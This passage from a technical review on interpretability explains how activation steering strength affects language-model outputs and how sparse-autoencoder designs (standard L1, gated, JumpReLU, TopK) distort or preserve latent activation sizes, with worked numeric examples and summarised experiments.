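Weak steering seems to have little effect when the score is a probability instead of log-odds. Suppose each unit of α adds 2 to the log-odds. Going from −6 to −4 raises the probability from 0.2% to 1.8%, which would be hard to detect in a small sample of replies. Going from −1 to 1 raises it from 27% to 73%, and going from 4 to 6 raises it only from 98.2% to 99.8%. A straight line in log-odds becomes a probability curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

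Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived such curves mathematically. Their simplified model has one vector for each context and one matrix that turns this vector into word scores. A concept is a set of words, and v is the average vector of contexts with the concept minus the average vector of contexts without it. For each word z, let M(z) be its average log-probability in the first group of contexts minus its average in the second. If p(z) is the word's probability without steering, its probability at strength α is

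p(z)·e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·e^(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over all words z′. With three invented words, two of which belong to the concept of joy, the formula gives:

| α | "the" (M = 0) | "happy" (M = 1) | "ecstatic" (M = 2) | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 72% | 22% | 6% | 28% |
| 2 | 41% | 34% | 25% | 59% |
| 3 | 13% | 29% | 58% | 87% |

The joy words together follow an S-shaped curve. "Happy" peaks near α = 2.2 and then falls as "ecstatic" overtakes it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most words have such a peak, and that words outside the concept reach theirs at a lower α than words inside it.

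The model in this example has no degrees of joy, since each word either belongs to the concept or doesn't, but stronger steering still makes its output look more intensely joyful. Steering favors "ecstatic" over "happy" because the probability of "ecstatic" differs more between joyful and other contexts, not because the word expresses more joy. In real text, extreme words may often be the most distinctive ones too, so a shift from "happy" to "ecstatic" is weak evidence that activation size encodes intensity.

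The theory also explains why weak steering can change behavior while adding little to the loss on the training data. At small strengths, this added loss rises with the square of α. In the example, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the gain in the joy words' probability, from about 1.1 to 2.3 percentage points, but quadruples the added loss, from about 0.0007 to 0.0027.

Experiments on eleven language models mostly confirmed these shapes. The share of replies that showed the concept usually followed an S-shaped curve, except in some cases where punctuation became the most likely next token. At very large strengths, normalization makes the output depend only on v, not on the prompt, because v already makes up nearly all of the activation. So a curve can flatten because of normalization, even if the concept has no maximum.

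According to Xu and colleagues, the model becomes incoherent because steering pushes activations outside the region where they normally lie, and later layers cannot handle such activations reliably. Formulas based on this idea fit the paper's curves well, but that does not establish the cause.

Some curves have other shapes. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered five traits. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew until the output suddenly collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, intermediate strengths made the model perform worse, and higher ones led to a new stable behavior. For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed the model's habit of asking the user. The paper concludes that coherence depends on a vector's direction and not just its size, because the autonomy vector still worked at α = 3 while the deference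 vector did not. But the deference vector was 2.7 times as long, so size alone could explain that difference.

### The usable range and side effects

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured how far one can steer a model before it loses other abilities. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet along sparse autoencoder directions for 29 features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20, and checked its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For every feature, accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The researchers estimated accuracy from only ten sampled answers per question, so they could have missed small losses.

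Many features had side effects even within the usable range. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased a measure of gender bias by 10% and a measure of age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the choice of anti-abortion answers by 50% and of anti-immigration answers by about 22%. A feature that responds to discussions of immigration increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 4%. The texts that activate a feature therefore don't fully predict the effect of increasing it. For example, an activation of 5 may reliably indicate that a text is about immigration, but adding 5 units may barely change the model's position on immigration.

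Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the steering strength α in two steps. The first is to find the strength at which the output degenerates or stops depending on the prompt. The second is to search below it for the strength at which the output expresses the concept most without the loss rising by more than a set amount. They also show that the best strength varies with the prompt.

### Rotation at fixed norm

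Adding αv changes both the length of an activation and its angle to v, and the same α produces a smaller relative change in a longer activation. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate the activation instead. They choose a plane that contains the feature's direction, rotate the part of the activation in that plane to a chosen angle, and leave the rest unchanged. This preserves the activation's norm. The angle sets the steering strength, so it doesn't need to be adjusted as norms grow across layers.

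*Selective Steering* (2026), which builds on this method, describes the angle as a continuous control over a behavior's intensity. But in an example from Vu and Nguyen, the replies to one request at 20°, 100°, 200° and 300° differed in kind, and included a refusal and an offer of a different kind of help. Rotating in one plane may also not be enough for concepts that lie on a curve, such as weekdays. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* moves activations along the fitted curve, which changes the output smoothly from one day to the next. Moving them along a straight path does not produce this smooth change.

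*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* tests whether concepts depend on an activation's angle or its norm. In seven models, probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity worked about as well when every activation had norm one, while probes that used only the norm did little better than guessing. Changing the norm can still improve fluency. When the method rotated every activation to a cosine of 0.7 with the concept's direction, increasing the norm by 20% reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the scores for the target concept by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

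Normalization removes a vector's extra length before the next step, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that a longer vector has more room for other information. The difference between longer and shorter vectors must arise when later layers add their outputs, which change the direction of a longer vector less.

### Slopes that differ between inputs

Tan and colleagues measured how consistently steering works across inputs. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's opinions and character traits, and seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each input, they fitted a straight line to the logit difference between the two answers as the strength changed. They call the line's slope *steerability*, and a negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

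Slopes varied widely within every set of questions, and in several sets almost half the questions had negative slopes. The average slope can hide this. If six questions have a slope of 2 and four have a slope of −1, the average is 0.8, so the vector appears to work.

Part of the variation came from the question format. Some vectors worked better when the answer that showed the trait was labeled "A", others when it was labeled "B", although the examples used to compute the vectors were balanced. The labels explained much of the variation in some sets, but most of it remained unexplained in others. Slopes for the same set were similar in the two models, so they seem to depend more on the questions than on the model.

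These reversals are evidence against the simple view that, for these traits, the size of the activation along v encodes the trait's intensity. If a model stored the amount of a trait along v, and later layers always used it in the same way, adding v should never reduce the trait. Either the model does not store the amount along v, or the effect of adding v depends on the rest of the activation.

The strength needed for a given effect also depends on the setting. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) tested steering on six models, in chat and as agents that use tools. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, steering reached half its full effect at a strength of 33.0 in chat and 20.6 in the agent, but the two fitted curves leveled off at nearly the same height. The effect in the agent was ten times the effect in chat at one strength and 16% smaller than in chat at another. A comparison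 at a single strength therefore can't show whether a vector has a larger maximum effect in one setting or just takes effect at a lower strength there.

Fitting a curve can also go wrong if the output becomes incoherent. In one of Pinto's tests on OLMo-2-7B, the agent's score rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30 and fell to about zero at 43. The fitted curve followed the fall instead of the rise and put the midpoint at 37. By that estimate, the agent needed 20 more units of strength than chat to reach half the effect, but the agent's measured scores first passed 0.5 at a strength about 4 units lower than in chat.

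### The length of a model's reasoning

The length of a model's reasoning is easier to measure than joy or sycophancy. Reasoning models write their reasoning between two markers before they answer. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recorded activations at the opening marker, before the model had written any reasoning. In models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, linear probes on these activations predicted the number of reasoning tokens for math questions, with correlations above 0.8.

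The questions came in five levels of difficulty. Sheng and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the easiest level from the average for each of the other four. The four vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosines of about 0.99. The vectors for harder questions were longer, roughly in proportion to the extra reasoning tokens.

They then multiplied the average of these vectors by strengths from −0.2 to 0.2 and added the result to the activations. As the strength became more negative, the reasoning got shorter and accuracy generally fell, but the length of the final answer stayed the same. Moderate positive steering lengthened the reasoning and raised average accuracy on three math tests by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest gain on any one test was 5.8 points, equivalent to fewer than two of its 30 problems. Stronger positive steering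 brought no further gains.

Much of the effect seems to come from a single token, the marker that ends the reasoning. Positive steering lowers its logit, and negative steering raises it. If the marker has a 0.1% chance of appearing at each step, the reasoning lasts 1,000 tokens on average. Lowering its logit by 0.1 extends the average to about 1,105 tokens, so small changes in the logit produce gradual changes in length.

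This is better evidence for a graded quantity than most steering results, because the probe, the vector lengths and the intervention all agree. But the vector lengths are group averages, so they could increase even if the direction only marked each question as hard or not hard. If the model marked none of the level 1 questions as hard, and 20, 40, 60 and 80% of those at levels 2 to 5, the four vectors would still have the same direction and get steadily longer.

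A simple two-way split can produce correlations as high as the probes', just as party membership can correlate that strongly with ideology scores. Plotting each question's projection separately would show whether the projections form two clusters or a continuous range.

### Stable regions

Experiments on small changes to activations make on-off responses plausible. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations A and B after the first layer, at the last token of each of two prompts. They replaced A with A + α(B − A), raised α from 0 to 1 in small steps, and measured how far the activation after the last layer moved.

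As the activation moved from that of "The house at the end of the street was very" to that of "The house at the end of the street was in", the output hardly changed at first, jumped partway through, and then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call areas where the output barely changes *stable regions*. Between prompts with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate, apparently because both activations lay in the same region.

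The test was repeated on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while the output of untrained models changed almost linearly. Hundreds or thousands of individual units switched sign between two prompts, even though the output typically jumped only once. Changing the activations after layer 7 instead of layer 1 gave smoother curves that still had a jump. Several other model families behaved similarly, but Gemma did not.

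A steering vector might therefore have little effect until it pushes an activation across a boundary, and then change the output abruptly. That would fit the hypothesis that networks reduce interference by rounding features toward 0 or 1. However, Janiak and colleagues moved activations between those of two real prompts, not along the direction of a concept, so their experiment does not show that steering changes the output abruptly on a single prompt.

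### Ten prompts with different thresholds

Suppose a joy feature is either on or off, and a model's replies to ten prompts switch from neutral to joyful at steering strengths of α = 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8. A neutral reply scores 0 and a joyful one scores 100.

| α | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that have switched | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
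| Average score | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 100 |

The average rises in a smooth S-shape, although each prompt scores either 0 or 100. A graded feature that raised every prompt's score to 10, then 20, then 40 and so on would give the same averages but different individual scores. At α = 5, the on-off feature gives six scores of 100 and four of 0, while the graded feature gives ten scores of 60.

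The prompts can switch at different strengths even if the model has a single fixed threshold. If the feature turns on at a projection of 10, and the unsteered projections are 8, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2, the prompts switch at exactly the strengths above. The shape of the curve then reflects how the unsteered projections are distributed, not how the model encodes joy.

*Curveball Steering* (2026) gives some evidence that inputs need pushes of different sizes, so any fixed push is a compromise. Janiak and colleagues note that their median curves could become sharper simply because jumps in different pairs of prompts move closer together, so they also measured the steepest slope for each pair separately. Bodin and colleagues likewise recorded the lowest strength at which each prompt's reply changed category. This shows how much the thresholds vary between prompts, but a two-category score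 cannot detect a gradual change within a prompt.

Sampling many replies to the same prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the replies can also switch one at a time. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) steered one feature of a Gemma model on three prompts about the model itself, such as a request to pick a subject it enjoys. The table gives the percentage of 36 replies at each strength:

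| α | Disclaimer about being an AI | Speaks as "we" | Flagged as degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 6% | 0% |
| −100 | 78% | 86% | 0% |
| −200 | 61% | 100% | 0% |
| −400 | 3% | 100% | 14% |

The percentages change gradually, but each reply either contains a disclaimer or doesn't. The curve therefore shows how often the model produces a disclaimer, not how strong the disclaimer is. (The last row is also less reliable than the final column suggests, since many replies at −400 were highly repetitive without triggering the filter.)

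Tan and colleagues measured logit differences, which are continuous for each question. But these compare two fixed answers, so a steady slope could mean that the model becomes more confident in one answer rather than expressing more of the trait.

A better test of intensity would follow each prompt separately as α rises and have people rate how joyful the replies are, counting only fluent replies that express joy. If these replies go from mildly to extremely joyful, a single on-off switch for joy can't explain the result. Heinzerling and Inui's edits to Karl Popper's birth year pass a similar test, because one prompt produced several intermediate years in the right order, though the steps were uneven.

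The steering strengths in such a test should also stay within the range of projections found in ordinary text. The task vectors in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* were much larger than the natural changes in the models' activations. Even if a model's output changes gradually as steering strength rises at that scale, the result might not show how the model uses the direction without steering.

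## Activation sizes in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder computes an activation size for each of its latents on every token, but these sizes may not accurately measure how strongly the model represents a concept. The autoencoder is a separate network, and its training can distort the sizes. Even an accurate size can be misleading, because the autoencoder may spread one quantity over many latents.

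### How the autoencoder sets a size

The autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a list of latent sizes f, then turns the list into a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction of one latent. The encoder matrix W_enc has its own set of weights for each latent, and the b's are offsets. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained all of these to minimize

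‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an *L1 penalty*, pushes the sizes toward zero, and λ sets its strength.

A latent's size can differ from the projection of x onto the latent's direction. The encoder weights can point in a different direction to cancel some of the interference from other features, and a negative offset keeps the latent at zero until the dot product of x with the encoder weights is large enough.

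### Shrinkage

Suppose only one latent is active, its direction has length one, and the true size of its feature is s. If the latent reports f, the loss is

(s − f)² + λf

The slope of this with respect to f is −2(s − f) + λ, which is zero at f = s − λ/2. If s is below λ/2, this value is negative, which the ReLU rules out, so the best the latent can do is report zero. With λ = 0.4:

| True size | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 5 |
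|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported size | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Share lost | 100% | 67% | 20% | 4% |

Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived this constant subtraction in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, and most later papers call it *shrinkage*. It preserves differences between the sizes of active features but not their ratios. If it subtracts 0.2, true sizes of 1 and 5 become 0.8 and 4.8, which are still 4 apart, but true sizes of 0.3 and 1 become 0.1 and 0.8, so their ratio rises from about 3.3 to 8. In Stevens's terms, shrinkage can turn a ratio scale into an interval scale. It also sets the weakest activations to zero.

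Wright and Sharkey measured the effect by training autoencoders on the six layers of Pythia-70m and comparing the norms of the reconstructions with those of the original activations. The ratio of reconstructed to original norm averaged 0.84 to 0.89 in the first five layers and 0.995 in the last.

A ratio below 1 need not be due to shrinkage, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the autoencoder finds the first feature exactly but misses the second, giving (3, 0). The ratio of the norms is 0.6, although the one size it reports is correct. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use

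γ = average of ‖x̂‖² / average of x̂·x

which is 9/9 = 1 in this example. If the autoencoder had reported 2.7 instead of 3, γ would be 7.29/8.1 = 0.9. In a one-layer language model and in Pythia-2.8B, standard autoencoders had a γ below 1, and in the one-layer model it fell further as λ increased. This is better evidence of shrinkage than the norms, though γ is a single figure for the whole dictionary and could hide latents that read too high.

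Wright and Sharkey tried to repair trained autoencoders by giving each latent a multiplier and training the multipliers without the penalty. A multiplier cannot fully undo a subtraction. If the penalty subtracts 0.2 from activations of 1 and 5, multiplying by 1.25 restores the first to 1 but raises the second to 6. Adding the missing amount back through the encoder's offset would work for every size, but when they retrained the offsets, far more latents became active, because the offset that shrinks real activations also keeps interference from activating latents.

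The multipliers alone reduced the reconstruction error by 6%. They also removed 16% of the extra perplexity caused by replacing Pythia-70m's real activations with the reconstructions. Retraining the decoder as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%. As the formula predicts, latents with weak activations needed larger corrections. But frequently active latents also needed larger corrections, which the formula does not explain.

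Wright and Sharkey suspect that *regression dilution* is a further source of error, one that would remain even without the penalty. When a line is fitted to noisy inputs, its slope comes out too shallow. If a feature's true sizes have a standard deviation of 0.3 and interference adds noise of 0.16, the best linear estimate shrinks any difference between two sizes to 78% of its true value.

### Separating presence from size

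In a standard autoencoder, one number determines both whether a latent is active and how large its activation is. The *gated* autoencoder of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues computes these separately. One reading determines whether the latent is active, and the sparsity penalty applies only to that reading. A second reading, which has its own offset but uses the same weights up to a scale factor, gives the size. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents as standard ones for a comparable reconstruction. Where the researchers measured shrinkage, they found little of it (γ was close to 1).

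Correcting the sizes accounted for only a small part of this improvement. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a standard autoencoder and trained only a new scale and offset for its sizes. This removed the shrinkage, but the reconstructions were still much worse than those of the gated version. The penalty evidently gives the autoencoder worse directions too, and correcting the sizes afterward doesn't change the directions they are measured along.

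Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) simplified the design in *Jumping Ahead*. Their *JumpReLU* leaves a reading unchanged if it exceeds a threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero. Each latent has its own learned threshold, and the penalty depends on the number of active latents instead of the sum of their sizes. For a single latent, outputting the true size s now adds λ to the loss, and outputting zero adds s². The loss is therefore lowest if the latent outputs s exactly when s exceeds √λ and zero otherwise. With λ = 0.04, the threshold is 0.2, the same as in the shrinkage example.

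*TopK* autoencoders have no penalty at all. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep the k largest readings on each token and set the rest to zero. The table shows what each design would report for four latents on one token, if their readings before any offset or threshold are 0.15, 0.3, 1 and 5:

| Design | 0.15 | 0.3 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
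| Standard, λ = 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Gated or JumpReLU, threshold 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 5 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by holding the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and searching for the latent sizes that best reconstructed each input. On average, these sizes were larger than the encoder's in standard autoencoders but not in TopK autoencoders. Adjusting individual TopK sizes still noticeably improved the reconstruction, so TopK removes the shrinkage but leaves some error in individual sizes.

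TopK also makes a latent's size depend on the other latents. It keeps an activation of 0.3 if it is among the k largest on its token and sets it to zero otherwise, even if the feature is equally strong in both cases. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relax the per-token limit by keeping the largest activations across a whole batch, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. After training, they replace this selection with a fixed threshold, so each latent's size no longer depends on the others. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) made the same change to an autoencoder trained with TopK on GPT-4o.

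The newer designs perform similarly. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations better than gated autoencoders with the same number of active latents, and at least as well as TopK. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK. BatchTopK preserved the model's predictions better than JumpReLU only in the sparsest setting, with 16 active latents per token.

In 2025, *SAEBench*, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, listed five alternatives to the ReLU. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), for example, uses TopK specifically to avoid shrinkage, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains all its autoencoders with BatchTopK and switches to a fixed threshold after training. Shrinkage is therefore mainly a concern for dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty on activation sizes.

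### Distortions that remain

Features that occur together can distort sizes in any of these designs. Suppose a feature for "superb" never occurs without a feature for praise, and their directions are orthogonal. With one latent for each feature, a superb review is represented by two latents of size 1. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions can represent the same review with a size of 1.41. This lowers the penalty whether it depends on total size (1.41 instead of 2) or on the number of active latents (one instead of two). The praise latent then has size 1 for a review that calls a film good, but 0 for one that calls it superb.

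Earlier work found this effect, called *absorption*, in Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reproduces it in small models. If the relative sizes of the two features vary, the praise latent sometimes has a small positive activation instead of zero. A strong feature can therefore produce a small activation because another latent has taken over part of it.

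How researchers scale activations before training also affects what a latent's size means. Gao and colleagues rescale every activation vector to length one, so their latents measure a feature's share of the vector. This is closer to what later layers receive after normalization. *Jumping Ahead* instead scales its whole dataset by a common factor, which preserves differences in length between vectors.

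### Weak and strong activations

Bricken and colleagues examined how the meaning of a latent changes with the size of its activation. They trained a dictionary of 4,096 latents on the MLP of a one-layer language model and found one that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation exceeds 5.

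For someone studying the model, a larger activation is thus stronger evidence of Arabic script. But a weak activation doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents Arabic script as less likely. The uncertainty may come from the measurement, as with a probe that learns to allow for noise. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a latent's direction may not exactly match the feature's. If the latent is tilted 10 degrees toward an unrelated feature, and that feature has size 5, it adds 0.87 to the latent's activation. This is enough to produce a weak false activation but not a strong one.

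A comparison with a second model supports this explanation. Bricken and colleagues trained another transformer on the same data from a different random initialization, then trained a separate dictionary on it. This dictionary also had an Arabic latent, and the activations of the two latents had a correlation of 0.91. But the second latent was more specific to Arabic at activations between 0 and 1, so some of the weak activity depends on the training run and not on the text.

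An activation of zero doesn't reliably show that a feature is absent either. In random samples, the first model's Arabic latent was inactive on the Arabic prefix "al-" five times, and each time a different latent for Arabic script was active.

The pattern holds beyond this one latent. A rater scored how well examples from 412 parts of the activation ranges of 162 latents and neurons fitted a common interpretation for each, without knowing which were latents and which were neurons. Strong activations of latents fitted their interpretations better than weak ones did. Researchers who look only at the strongest examples will therefore overestimate how clear a latent's meaning is.

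Larger activations also have larger effects. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens, especially where the latent had been more active. In a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the logits is proportional to its activation, apart from normalization, so an activation of 6 raises the log-odds of an Arabic token over a neutral one by about twice as much as an activation of 3. The size works here like confidence about the next token, even though Arabic script is either present or absent.

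Size is harder to isolate with automated tests. *Jumping Ahead* gave Google's Gemini Flash examples with a latent's sizes rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 10, had it write an explanation of the latent, and then asked it to predict the sizes from the explanation. The average correlation between predicted and actual sizes was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for gated latents. But an explanation that describes only when a latent is on can still produce a good correlation, because the latent's size is zero on many tokens. A test of whether the sizes mean anything would have to leave out the zeros.

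Removing weak activations seems to make latents easier to explain. Gao and colleagues described latents with simple word patterns, such as a particular word followed by any other. In TopK autoencoders, these patterns captured over 1.5 times as large a share of the activations as in standard autoencoders with a similar number of active latents, and they produced only slightly more false alarms.

### Latents that are only on or off

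If weak activations are mostly noise, one could discard the sizes altogether. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tried this in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* by replacing every positive size with 1 after the TopK step. Most of their tests used *transcoders*, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict an MLP's output from its input. They hoped to remove weak activations like those of one ordinary latent, which responded to documentation inside Python code in the top 70% of its activations but to a wide range of other text in the weaker ones.

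They had Llama 3.1 write an explanation of each latent and use it to tell tokens that activate the latent from tokens that don't. The table gives the results for SmolLM2-1.7B as F1 scores, which combine the rates of misses and false alarms into one number, with 1 as a perfect score:

| | On-off latents | Graded latents |
|---|---|---|
| All latents weighted equally | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Latents weighted by how often they are active | 0.80 | 0.66 |

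These figures come from a single training run. In the smaller SmolLM2-135M, with three training runs per setting, on-off latents also did at least as well as graded ones when all latents had equal weight. When latents were weighted by how often they were active, this advantage disappeared, and graded latents often did better. Some on-off latents were active extremely often, in one case on more than half of all tokens, and these made little sense. No graded latent was active on more than 10% of tokens.

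Quirke and colleagues suggest that the information once stored in weak activations had moved into these frequent latents. On-off latents also reconstructed activations less accurately, and the model's loss increased more when their reconstructions replaced the original activations. Quirke and colleagues do not recommend on-off latents for most purposes. Activation sizes therefore seem to carry information the model uses, but this could be many small, unrelated pieces of information rather than how much of each named concept is present.

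The F1 scores don't show which, because they measure only whether a latent is active. A graded latent scores lower if its weak activations are ambiguous, but no higher if the size of its activation accurately reflects how strong something is. On-off latents also did well when simple classifiers used a few latents to detect whether a concept was present. After some further training of both versions, the classifiers were more accurate with on-off latents at three of four layers, for example 77.3% against 74.5% at the last layer tested. Quirke and colleagues propose mixing both kinds of latent in one dictionary, since some concepts are naturally continuous and others are not.

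### One quantity spread over many latents

Continuous quantities raise a different problem, because the value may depend on which latent is active. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for years near 1970 and another for years near 1980, with these sizes:

| Year in the text | Latent for 1970 | Latent for 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 5 | 0 |
| 1973 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 1975 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1980 | 0 | 5 |

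As with the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one latent's size is ambiguous, but two sizes together identify the year. A size of 2.5 on the 1970 latent could mean 1965 or 1975. For 1973, the 1970 and 1980 latents have sizes 3.5 and 1.5, and the average of 1970 and 1980 weighted by those sizes is 1973. Doubling both sizes to 7 and 3 doesn't change the average, so the total could represent something else, such as confidence. Shrinkage would bias the average. For example, subtracting 1 from each of the original sizes leaves 2.5 and 0.5, which give 1971.7.

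Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied when autoencoders divide a quantity like this among many latents. They trained standard autoencoders on points from a circle of radius 1. With 4, 8 or 24 latents, each latent covered its own arc, and the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, until they had several dozen. The L1 penalty on total activation size helps explain why. If the latents lie along the axes, a point at 45 degrees needs two activations of 0.71, for a total of 1.41, while a latent that points straight at it needs an activation of only 1.

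When the points' distance from the center varied between 0.5 and 2, adding latents stopped helping the autoencoders after about two per dimension, or four for a circle. JumpReLU autoencoders behaved the same way. A likely reason is that a latent's offset no longer limits it to a fixed arc. With an offset of −0.9, a latent activates on points within 26 degrees of its direction at distance 1, on points within 63 degrees at distance 2, and on no points at distance 0.5.

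Under Olah's definition of linearity, a feature's intensity is its distance from the center. If intensity varies, the autoencoder may learn two latents for each axis, one per direction. For a quantity along a straight line, such as degrees from neutral toward praise or criticism, each latent's activation can then measure the distance from neutral on its side. On a circle, the size of a single activation still depends on both position and intensity. For example, a size of 1 on a latent that points toward Wednesday could mean Wednesday at an intensity of 1 or Tuesday at an intensity of 1.6.

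Michaud and colleagues worry about splitting mainly because it could take up latents needed for other features. In one simulation, a very common feature lay on a curve or surface where adding latents kept improving the fit, and all other features were on or off. An autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. They leave open whether real autoencoders have this problem. If many latents covered one curve, their directions should be nearly parallel, but few latents in Gemma Scope had neighbors that close. In one Gemma Scope autoencoder, they checked the latents with the closest neighbors, and those neighbors were never active. Autoencoders for the image model Inception-v1 had many more near-parallel latents, but some of these may simply be duplicates.

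Splitting occurs in language models, as Haiku's character-count features show. It can also divide a concept by context instead of by value. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different settings. If a praise latent split this way into one for films and another for restaurants, a low reading on the film latent would not indicate how warmly a restaurant review praises the food.

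Before using a latent's activation as a measurement, a researcher should therefore look for other latents that have similar directions or activate on overlapping examples, and combine their contributions. In the absorption example, the praise latent has an activation of 1 for a good film and 0 for a superb one. The latent that replaces it on the superb film has an activation of 1.41 and points 45 degrees away from the praise direction, so it contributes 1.41 × cos 45° = 1 to the projection onto that direction. Projecting the whole reconstruction onto the praise direction therefore gives 1 for both films. A single projection won't work for years, which lie on a curve, so the researcher has to compare the activations of neighboring latents.
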